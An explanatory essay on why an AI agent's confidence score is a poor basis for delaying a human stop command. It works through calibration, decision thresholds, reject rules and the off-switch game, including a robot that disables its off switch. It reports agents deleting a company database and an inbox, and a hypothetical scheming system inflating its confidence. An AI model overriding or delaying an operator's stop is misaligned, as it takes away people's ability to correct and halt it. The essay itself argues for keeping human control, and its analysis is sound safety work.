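# Why an AI system's confidence is an unreliable reason to delay a human stop command

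## Stop commands, confidence signals and the gate between them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task with little supervision over many steps, such as editing files, running commands or changing records. People who run agents need a way to halt them. On an industrial machine, a stop command is normally unconditional, but a designer can also make stopping depend on how confident the system is that its work is going well. Whether that could ever be sensible depends on what the confidence figure measures, and on whether the person who orders the stop or the system it interrupts is the better judge of whether to stop.

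Suppose an agent is moving customer records in a live database from old tables to new ones. It copies a batch, checks the count, deletes the originals and starts the next batch. The operator sees an unexpected deletion in the log and orders the agent to stop. Before halting it, the software checks whether the agent is at least 95% confident that the migration is correct. The agent's confidence is 97%, so the software lets it run for another thirty seconds while it prompts the operator to confirm.

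Software can do a lot of damage in thirty seconds. In April 2026 Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's entire production database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the hosting provider's interface then wiped the backups too. Two months earlier, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, posted that an agent was deleting her inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Unlike in Yue's case, the stop control in the database example with the thirty-second delay works, but somebody has added the delay on purpose.

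A stop command is an order from an authorised person for the system to stop acting immediately. The term comes from machine safety. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and an emergency stop, if the machine has one, must work at all times and in every operating mode. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, specifies that a single human action triggers the stop and that the stop overrides other functions.

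A confidence gate is a rule that delays or refuses an intervention when the system's confidence is at or above a threshold. Write c for the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and t for the threshold. The rule is then:

delay the stop if c ≥ t; otherwise stop at once.

In the example, t is 0.95 and c is 0.97, so the operator waits. The gate would delay every stop if t were 0 and none if t were above 1. The delay can last a fixed number of seconds, until the current step ends, until the operator confirms, or indefinitely, which is a refusal. It doesn't include the time the software needs to halt cleanly, because that time doesn't depend on c. For example, the database might need two seconds to undo a half-finished change.

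### Where the number comes from

Engineers obtain c in four common ways. They developed most of these methods on question answering, where there is a definite answer. For an agent halfway through a job, the "answer" has to be something like its judgment that the migration is correct.

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt, which requests an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. If the reply contains 80, the software sets c to 0.80. This is called reported confidence, a term that also covers phrases such as "almost certain". The method needs no access to the model's internals. But the model generates the number as it does any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the number matches the chance of success.

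Token probabilities give a confidence figure without the model having to state one. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is added to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. That product shrinks with length regardless of quality. For example, ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore uses the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n probabilities, which is 0.95 in both cases. The geometric mean still measures how probable a particular wording was, so a model with five good ways to phrase one correct answer may give each of them a low probability.

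Some variants get round this by asking a narrower question. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes one in which the model must label a proposed answer true or false, and the software calculates c from the score of that single token. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages the ten digits that could follow once the model has begun a confidence score with "0.", weighting each digit by its probability. This average can differ a good deal from the digit the model would print, because the model may print a 9 that was only slightly more probable than a 6.

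The software can also ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. If eight of ten agree, c is 0.8. Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can agree in different words, so Hobelsberger and colleagues have other models judge how similar in meaning each pair is. They also point out that a model scores high if it repeats the same wrong answer every time. With a stop command, somebody also has to wait for the extra runs.

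The last common source is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Activations are the numbers each layer of the network produces as the model works. Researchers train the probe on activations from many answers, each marked right or wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 to give c. Internal confidence is confidence computed from activations or token probabilities rather than stated by the system.

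These signals are not interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model's token probabilities can match its success rate well while its stated confidence matches badly, or the reverse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a possible reason. Miao and Ungar found that the activations carry signals for calibration and stated confidence in directions at right angles to each other. If that holds generally, an engineer can infer little about one from the other. A report that an agent was 97% confident is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how that figure was obtained.

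### Calibration and discrimination

Whatever its source, c can be good or bad in two separate respects, calibration and discrimination. It is well calibrated if confidence matches frequency, so about 80% of the cases given 80% turn out right. It discriminates well if good runs get higher scores than bad ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the cases into groups of similar confidence, often ten equal bands between 0 and 1, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

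ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Discrimination, or how well a confidence score separates successes from failures, is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

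The table lists twenty invented database runs. If no one stopped them, fourteen would succeed and six would fail. Three systems, A, B and C, report their confidence in each run, and an operator issues a stop command in every run.

| Runs | Result if left alone | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | success | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 | failure | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11–15 | success | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
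| 16–20 | failure | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| **Stops delayed at t = 0.70** | | 20, of which 6 failing runs | 10, of which 1 failing run | 20, of which 6 failing runs |
| **Stops delayed at t = 0.95** | | none | none | 20, of which 6 failing runs |

System A reports 70% confidence on every run and is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence is still useless for deciding whether to delay a stop, because it is the same for a run that is about to destroy the database as for one that is going fine. A gate that uses this figure delays either every stop or none, depending on the threshold t. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same 70% example and observe that a system can push its ECE towards zero just by predicting its overall accuracy every time. A low ECE in a test report therefore doesn't show that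 the signal can distinguish one run from another.

B has the same ECE as A, but its scores help distinguish successes from failures. Nine of its ten runs at 0.90 succeed, as do five of its ten at 0.50. Pairing each of the fourteen successes with each of the six failures gives 84 pairs. The success has the higher score in 45 pairs, an equal score in 34 and a lower score in 5. Counting each tie as half gives (45 + 17) ÷ 84, or 0.74.

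C ranks the runs perfectly, and yet it would be the most dangerous of the three behind a gate at 0.95, because all its scores lie above the line. Someone who knew how past runs had ended could repair C by moving t to 0.97, which would delay the fourteen good runs and none of the bad ones. No choice of t repairs A. (C's ECE also shows how much the measure depends on the grouping: with the 0.96s and 0.99s in separate groups it comes to 0.295, not 0.28.)

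The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), combines both qualities into one number. Lower is better, and B scores best at 0.17, against 0.21 for A and 0.28 for C. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe, provided nothing else depends on the forecast. A confidence gate violates that condition because whether the system gets to continue also depends on the forecast.

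Real signals can be as lopsided as the invented ones. Hobelsberger and colleagues gave school maths problems to a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It reported 98.8% confidence on average but got only 65% right, and the AUROC of its reports was 0.55. For the average to be that high, at least three quarters of the reports must have been above 95%, so a gate at that threshold would have closed on most of the problems even though about a third of the answers were wrong. Token probabilities on the same kind of problem reached a much better AUROC of 0.84, but the researchers had rescaled the scores to fit the range found in their own test set, so a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a similar gap for models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, in which probes had an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on items where stated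 confidence was close to guessing. These are all small models, so the results show that the signals can diverge, but not how far they diverge in the largest systems.

An operator who wants to know how well a model's confidence is calibrated would mostly have to measure it themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

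### Calling a human in and holding a human off

Most agent software that uses confidence uses it to decide when to call a human. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such software, lists confidence below a threshold among the common triggers for halting and asking a human. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent calls a human if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so even a highly confident agent must ask before it permanently deletes something.

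DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive where the threshold should be. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, E the cost of an error and L the cost of a human's time. Acting costs (1 − p) × E on average and asking costs L, so the agent should ask whenever p is below 1 − L/E. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 0.75. An agent that overestimates its chances by 0.10 will in effect use 0.65, and so stay silent in cases where it should have asked. (Overestimates were the more common error in their tests, in about two thirds of the combinations of model and condition.)

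A confidence gate on a stop command lets an AI system delay a human's stop when its confidence is high. The nearest established example is in robotics, where a person with a joystick and a robot's planner steer an arm together. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) write in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* that when the robot is highly confident about what the user wants, the user often loses control authority and, if the robot has guessed wrong, ends up fighting the assistance.

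Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, built an arm that limits the problem in two ways. The arm's movement is a weighted mixture,

movement = (1 − α) × human command + α × robot command,

where the robot's share α grows with its confidence but never goes above 0.8, so that the person always keeps some control. The person's resistance also counts against the robot's confidence. The formula adds up to 0.7 for being close to an object and up to 0.3 for agreement between the two commands, and when the person pushes directly away from the object the 0.3 becomes −0.3. Confidence in that object can then be at most 0.4. The gate in the database example has neither protection. The operator's order changes nothing in c, and above the threshold her share of control during the delay is zero.

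Some designs fall between the two uses and let confidence decide whether anyone is told about an action. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) proposes that an agent repairing charging stations act without notice when its confidence is above 0.90, notify the operator between 0.85 and 0.90, ask for confirmation between 0.70 and 0.85, and leave anything lower to manual repair.

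Overconfidence does different damage in the two uses. When low confidence is used to call in a human, an overconfident agent fails to send a warning, but somebody may still notice the trouble unaided. When confidence is used to gate a stop command, somebody has already noticed the trouble, and the overconfident agent overrides her. With t at 0.95 and the same overestimate of 0.10, the gate delays stops in runs whose true chance of success is only 0.85, so the tolerated risk of failure is 15% instead of the intended 5%. Underconfidence produces needless calls in the first use, while in the second the stop simply takes effect, as it would without a gate.

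One error can also cause both failures. If both rules use the same score, the overestimate that kept the agent from asking about the deletion remains when the operator finds the deletion herself.

### The mistaken stop and the mistaken agent

The operator may be wrong. Perhaps the agent had already copied and counted the records whose deletion alarmed her, and halting now would leave half the customers in the old tables and half in the new, with a booking system that reads only one set. The agent has been through every table, so it has more information than the operator, who has seen one line of a log. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the ability to halt them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, written after the bill was introduced, points out that a shutdown can disrupt critical services that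 rely on the model. It also asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to order one.

Safety law allows for part of this. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it exempts machines on which one would not reduce the risk. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. But the Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions beforehand, in a risk assessment, and prohibits the machine from changing them as it learns if the change could create a hazard. A confidence gate instead determines whether to delay a stop only when the command arrives, based on a confidence score from the system being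 told to halt.

The question is whether any value of c, from any source, could be good enough to make an authorised person wait. The main reason for doubt is that an agent's confidence and its actions come from the same picture of the situation. If the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, that one mistake produces both the deletions and the 97%. Preference fine-tuning, which trains a model towards answers that people (or a model of their judgments) prefer, can also inflate the number. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it now meets, can make a figure that was accurate in testing inaccurate. A scheming system, meaning one that pursues goals its overseers do not share and hides this from them, would have a reason to report a high number whatever its real chances were. The operator's doubt, by contrast, came from a line in a log,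 so it carries some weight even if she understands the database less well than the agent does.

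## What a confidence score would have to mean when a stop order arrives

In the database example, the agent's 97% is at best the probability that the migration will turn out correct. To decide whether the operator should wait, the software instead needs p, the probability that letting the agent continue is better than stopping it, given that an authorised person has just ordered it to stop.

### A certain success and a justified stop

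An agent can reach a correct answer by a bad route, so the chance that its answer is correct is not p. Suppose an agent reads a patient's hospital record to find out whether she developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It correctly answers yes without looking up her earlier blood tests. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on audits of this kind. Its framework allows a different definition of success for each workflow, so a hospital can require the right evidence and procedure as well as the right verdict. Confidence in the verdict is then weak evidence that the run will pass.

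The chance that the whole task will succeed is closer to p, but it can be 100% even when the stop is right. Suppose the migration is certain to move every record intact, and the agent will delete the last of the old tables at four o'clock. At half past three, the company's lawyer phones the operator to say that the old tables are evidence in a lawsuit and nobody may delete them. The operator orders a stop, and she is right to, because finishing the migration would destroy evidence. Better calibration wouldn't help, because nothing the agent has read mentions the phone call.

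Estimating the chance that the operator wants the migration to succeed would not fix this, because she can want it to succeed and still be right to stop it. For example, on a Friday afternoon, the copying might slow the booking system so badly that customers can't collect their cars. She would still want the migration finished, but would want it to wait until that night.

Users stop AI agents for reasons that have little to do with failure. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a software vendor's summary of Anthropic's research on its coding agent, Claude Code, lists several. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, because the agent seemed stuck or slow in 17%, and because they had had enough help to continue alone in 7%. The agent may have been working well when users stopped it because they no longer needed help. When users interrupted to supply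 missing context, they knew something the agent did not, so its confidence could not have reflected it.

Stopping can also be a mistake when an agent's confidence in success is close to zero. The agent may be sure that the migration will fail because the new tables lack a column, yet it may be better to let it finish the current batch than to leave the records split between the old and new tables. So a score that perfectly predicted whether the task would succeed could still be too high or too low as an estimate of p.

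### The stop order as evidence

Even if success and p always went together, the score would still need a correction. Operators stop bad runs more often than good ones, so a stop order is itself evidence that something is wrong. (The off-switch game, a simple model of a machine that can choose whether to let a person switch it off, rests on a similar point.)

An invented example shows how large the correction can be. A run is good if continuing it would be better than stopping it, and bad if stopping it would be better. Of 10,000 runs, 200 are bad. The system is highly confident on 90% of the good runs and 40% of the bad ones. Operators stop 80% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones, regardless of the system's confidence.

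| | Good runs | Bad runs | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 9,800 | 200 | 98% |
| High confidence | 8,820 | 80 | 99.1% |
| Stop ordered | 98 | 160 | 38% |
| High confidence and stop ordered | 88 | 64 | 58% |

Someone who tested this system on all 10,000 runs would find that 99.1% of the high-confidence runs were good. If the system had given each of those runs a score of 0.99, it would look almost perfectly calibrated at that score. But nobody tries to stop most of them. The gate delays an order only in the 152 high-confidence runs where someone gives a stop order, and 64 of those are bad. In those runs, a score of 0.99 would correspond to only a 58% chance that the run is good.

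The odds that a run is good start at 49 to 1. High confidence is 2.25 times as common among good runs as among bad ones (90% against 40%), so it raises the odds to about 110 to 1. A stop order is 80 times as common among bad runs as among good ones (80% against 1%), so it divides the odds by 80, leaving about 1.4 to 1. The order outweighs the confidence score because these operators are much better than the score at telling good runs from bad.

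*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a general formula for this correction. It converts a probability that is right for one population into the right probability for another with a different share of positive cases. Here, 98% of all runs are good but only 38% of stopped runs are, and the formula turns 99.1% into 58%. A designer who knew how operators behaved could therefore correct the score before comparing it with the threshold. In this example, a gate set at 95% would then never delay a stop order. For the corrected score to reach 95%, a high score that occurs on 90% of good runs would have to occur on fewer than 3% of bad ones.

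The 40% in the example is invented, but researchers have measured similar figures on a simpler task. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers and give a probability for each verdict. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 41% of its wrong verdicts on one benchmark and 25% on another. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 53% and 68%. JEV, a specialised model that outputs only verdicts and probabilities, had the lowest shares, 21% and 12%. The paper's figures also imply that about nine in ten of GPT-6 Astra's correct verdicts reached 0.9, much as in the example. If the example used 12% instead of 40% and nothing else changed, 82% of the delayed orders would concern good runs. However, choosing between two answers is a much shorter job than migrating a database, so an agent's figures could be quite different.

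The example also assumes that confidence and stop orders are independent within each kind of run, which may well be false. Bad runs with high confidence might look fine from outside, so that operators miss more of them. If operators catch 40% of these runs instead of 80%, the gate delays 88 mistaken orders and 32 justified ones, and p rises to 73%. But if operators can see the score, they may hesitate to stop a run with a high one, so someone who orders a stop despite a score of 97% probably has a strong reason. Suppose this hesitation halves the number of good high-confidence runs they stop, from 88 to 44, while they stop as many bad ones as before. Then p falls to 41%.

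### When a delay pays

At 58%, most of the orders the gate delays are mistaken, which counts in the gate's favour. But whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from delaying a correct order compared with obeying a mistaken one immediately.

Let L be the harm done by delaying a justified stop, and V the loss avoided by delaying a mistaken one. (This L has nothing to do with the L in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, which stood for the cost of a human's time.) A delay avoids V with probability p and does harm L with probability 1 − p. On average it pays only if

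p × V > (1 − p) × L,

which rearranges to

p > L ÷ (L + V).

If L and V are equal, the threshold is 50%. If L is ten times V, it is 91%, and if L is ninety-nine times V, it is 99%. With the 58% from the example, a delay is worthwhile only if L is below about 1.4 V. So if thirty more seconds of wrongful deletions would cause £1,000 of damage, the delay has to avoid at least £725 of loss each time the stop is mistaken.

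Suppose L is ten times V, which puts the threshold for p at 91%. A designer who forgets the correction would use 99.1% for p and conclude that each delay gains 0.9 V on average. The true value of p is 58%, so each delay actually loses 3.6 V on average.

The same threshold appears wherever people weigh two unequal mistakes. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a $1,000 payment, approving is $1,020 worse than refusing if the payment is fraudulent, and refusing is $40 worse than approving if it is legitimate. The bank should approve only if the payment is more than 96% likely to be legitimate, so at 90% it should refuse, even though the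 customer is probably honest. Likewise, it can be right to stop an agent at once even when its run is probably good.

Doctors use the rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces one version to Pauker and Kassirer. In that version, the threshold is H ÷ (H + B), where H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease and B is the net benefit of treating someone who does. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat possible malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

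Djulbegovic and colleagues add that patients may weigh harms and benefits differently, and that the original model left this out. This also matters for the gate, because somebody has to put values on L and V. A software vendor that cares mostly about finished jobs and a customer who cares mostly about her data could set very different thresholds for the same agent. If L and V are equal in money but the customer counts lost data double, her threshold is 67% instead of 50%.

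V is also easy to overestimate. When the software holds an order for thirty seconds and asks the operator to confirm it, a mistaken stop still goes ahead unless she withdraws it. Suppose a mistaken stop costs £4,000 in repairs and lost bookings, and operators withdraw one mistaken order in four when asked. V is then £1,000. L isn't reduced in the same way, because the agent keeps deleting records for thirty seconds whether or not the operator confirms. If she sometimes withdraws a justified order because of the prompt, L is even larger.

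L also has to be the harm in the bad runs where the gate delays the stop. That harm may be worse than average if the mistake that causes the damage also makes the agent confident.

### Jumpy operators and costly interruptions

The gate does much better if operators stop runs at the slightest alarm. Suppose they stop 10% of good runs instead of 1%, and still stop 80% of bad ones. The gate then delays 882 orders in good runs and the same 64 in bad ones. About 93% of the delayed orders are mistaken, and a delay is worthwhile on average as long as L is below about 14 V. This is the best statistical case for a gate, because 980 of the 1,140 stop orders are false alarms and a signal that can pick out some of them is useful.

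It is hard to say which rate is realistic, and the Claude Code figures don't establish it because they are shares of interruptions, not of runs. The rate probably depends on V. People stop runs freely when they lose little by stopping, and in that case the gate can save little. When a mistaken stop would lose a lot, operators have a reason to be careful, so they stop fewer good runs and p falls. The gate is therefore useful only when operators are nervous and interrupting the run would lose a lot. That can happen, for instance when a new employee on the night shift can't tell a routine deletion from a dangerous one.

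V is small whenever the agent can resume where it left off. If the migration software saves its position after every batch, a mistaken stop might waste £5 of somebody's time, while delaying a justified stop might lose £5,000 of records. The threshold is then 99.9%. Even if operators stop 10% of good runs, the example's 93% is well below that. Much of the office work that agents do is like this, or could be if designers had them save progress more often, and for such work a confidence gate loses more than it saves.

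V can be very large in a physical operation. If a crane halts with a steel beam half in place on its supports, the beam may slip and fall. Suppose V is twenty times L, which puts the threshold at about 5%. In the original example, where operators stop 1% of good runs, p after a stop order is 58% when confidence is high and about 9% when it is low (10 good runs against 96 bad ones). Both are above 5%, so the crane should finish seating the beam whatever the score is. Engineers can build that into a controlled stop, which brings a machine to rest in a planned way.

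In that example, the score changes the right decision only when L is between about 0.1 V and 1.4 V. Above that range the system should always stop at once, and below it the system should always finish the dangerous movement first. If operators stop 10% of good runs, the range becomes about V to 14 V. A better score would widen the range.

### Chow's reject rule

In machine recognition, the threshold idea goes back to getting machines to read print. Worn type and smudges make some characters ambiguous, and a machine that has to name every character will make mistakes. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, weighted the consequences of each possible decision, including rejecting a character without naming it, and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970),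 gives the best rejection rule, now known as Chow's rule, and works out how errors fall as rejections rise.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the general rule that a machine should answer if the expected loss from answering is below the loss from declining to answer, and otherwise decline. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold for calling in a human is the same rule, with the human's time as the loss from declining. The threshold for a stop order also comes from comparing expected losses, but the choice is between delaying the order and obeying it. The probability p in that comparison must also take account of the judgment the operator has already made.

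Chow's rule assumes that the costs are known. Franc and colleagues point out that this is difficult when an error and a rejection have costs in different units. A delayed stop might cost customer records and a mistaken one might cost an hour of downtime, with no obvious way to compare the two. Their paper describes an alternative in which the designer limits the error rate among accepted answers and then accepts as many as possible. For a gate, that could mean requiring that at most 5% of the orders it delays are justified. In the 10,000-run example the share is 42%, so the gate could not delay any. Franc and colleagues prove that this approach leads to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a cut-off on the expected loss. The designer therefore still needs a trustworthy probability, even without having to assign a cost to a rejection.

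As *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) explains, Chow also assumed that the true probabilities are fully known, which they rarely are in practice, and later work by Fumera and colleagues showed that his rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar observation about theoretical work that treats confidence scores as given. In practice, somebody has to derive the scores from the model, and the quality of the decisions depends heavily on how good those scores are.

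A wrong p doesn't always matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so with a threshold of 0.8, true figures of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. If L equals V, the gate's threshold is 50%, and the error is harmless because both the raw 99.1% and the corrected 58% are above it. If L is ten times V, the threshold is 91%, which lies between the two figures, so the uncorrected score leads to the wrong decision every time.

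Designers can avoid some of this by choosing the threshold from data. Li and colleagues did so for a system that accepts JEV's verdict when its confidence is high and otherwise asks GPT-6 Astra. To stay within half a percentage point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy, the system could accept every JEV verdict on one benchmark, but it needed a threshold of 0.8 on a second and 0.99 on a third. They conclude that the threshold has to be set on the kind of work the system will actually do. For a confidence gate, that means runs in which somebody has ordered a stop. (Even then, a threshold that suited past runs may not suit new conditions.)

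Stopped runs are hard to learn from because nobody sees how they would have ended. Chatrath and colleagues note that if a person only reviews an agent's finished work, testers can replay saved runs to test a different review rule. If the intervention changes what happens next, testers have to run the agent again under the new rule or simulate that run. A stop does change what happens next, so a log of stopped migrations contains the confidence scores and the stop orders but not the outcomes that would show whether the orders were mistaken.

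## The off-switch game: when a system's own certainty decides whether it obeys

The off-switch game places a system's confidence in the best possible conditions. Its robot, which can stand for any AI system, has only one goal, to do what is best for the human who holds its off switch. The robot also estimates the right thing, the probability that continuing would be better for her than stopping. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether such a robot leaves the switch alone depends on how certain the robot is and how well the human decides.

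### The three moves

The robot is considering an action, such as deleting a batch of old records, and it moves first. It can act at once without giving the human a say, for instance by disabling the switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

Let U be what the action is worth to the human. If the action goes ahead, the human and the robot both score U. If the robot is off, both score 0. The human's choice depends on U, but the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. Its incentive to leave the switch alone, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

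Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is an average weighted by the robot's probabilities, and π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U. For the robot, acting at once is worth E[U] and switching itself off is worth 0.

Theorem 1 of the paper deals with a rational human, who allows every action worth more than zero and stops every action worth less. In this case, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, while waiting is worth 9.9 because the human would stop the bad action, so Δ is 1. If the robot were 99.99% sure instead, Δ would fall to 0.01 but still be positive. The robot therefore never gains by overriding a rational human, however confident it is.

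Waiting helps the robot for the same reason that free information helps a buyer. Someone who gets a free survey before buying a house can't do worse on average than someone who buys without one, because the survey changes the decision only when there is a reason to change it. The robot likewise learns from the human's choice whether U is above or below zero. If she chose by flipping a coin, the robot would learn nothing, and it would do better to act, because waiting would yield on average only half of the 8.9 that acting yields.

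Unlike a buyer, who can ignore a bad survey, a robot that has waited for a human's decision can't ignore the off switch. This doesn't matter if the human is rational, but if she sometimes stops good actions, the robot has to weigh what it learns from her against the benefits lost through her mistakes.

A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn by waiting, so waiting is optimal only if the human is rational, according to the paper's Corollary 1. For example, if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 and the human wrongly stops 15% of good actions, waiting lowers the average payoff by 1.5. The robot would make the same calculation if its certainty were mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly could cause a disaster if it lacked a fact that she had. The lawyer's phone call about the old tables is such a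 fact.

### An override caused by a wrong probability

Suppose the human stops every bad action but also wrongly stops 15% of good ones. The robot still believes the chance of harm is 1%, but the true chance is 10%.

| | If the chance of harm is 1% | If the chance of harm is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 8.9 | −1 |
| Wait for this human | 8.4 | 7.65 |
| Wait for a rational human | 9.9 | 9 |
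| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot compares 8.9 with 8.4 and overrides her. With the correct probability, it would have compared −1 with 7.65 and waited. The human and the payoffs are the same in both columns and the robot's reasoning is sound, so only the error in its confidence causes the override.

A much smaller error could also change the robot's decision. Acting and waiting are equally good when the chance of harm is about 1.48%, so a robot that puts that chance at 1% overrides the human, and one that puts it at 1.5% waits. A designer who let the robot decide would need its confidence to distinguish 99% from 98.5%, but the average confidence of the small Llama model tested on school maths was off by 34 percentage points.

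Wrongly overriding also loses far more than wrongly obeying. If the chance of harm is 1%, as the robot estimates, overriding gains 0.485. If it is really 10%, overriding loses 8.65. A designer who thought these were the only two possibilities should let the robot override only if she were more than 94.7% sure that its estimate was right. She can't get that assurance from the robot's own 99% confidence, because she is unsure whether that confidence is accurate.

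In the game the robot decides before the human does, while a confidence gate acts after the order has arrived. This turns out not to matter. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of each move for any set of beliefs. It follows from their analysis that acting beats waiting when

P(good) × P(stopped if good) × average gain > P(bad) × P(stopped if bad) × average loss.

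In the example, the left side is 0.99 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.485 and the right side is 0.01 × 1 × 100 = 1. The comparison includes only actions that the human would stop, because acting and waiting have the same result for all the others. This comparison is equivalent to checking whether the chance that the action is good exceeds L ÷ (L + V), which is 90.9% when L is 100 and V is 10. After a stop order, the robot's belief implies a 93.7% chance that the action is good, so it carries on, although the true chance is 57%.

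### A human who makes small mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who mostly errs when little is at stake. The chance that she allows an action is

π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choices approach coin flips. With β at about 5.8, she wrongly stops 15% of actions worth +10, as in the example, but allows only about one in 34 million of those worth −100. That is generous to the human. A real operator can miss a catastrophe simply because nothing on her screen shows it.

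If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope of π shows how strongly her choices respond to the action's value. The first term is therefore the benefit of her judgment, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss her interference would cause if it were random. As the robot becomes certain, σ² goes to zero and only the second term remains.

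A designer might try to solve the problem by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy reading of the human's preferences. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. When it had more actions to choose from, it lost more usefulness for the same gain in deference. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

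### The toddler and the operator

The best example in favor of a system that doesn't always obey is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and a toddler can't tell good driving from bad.

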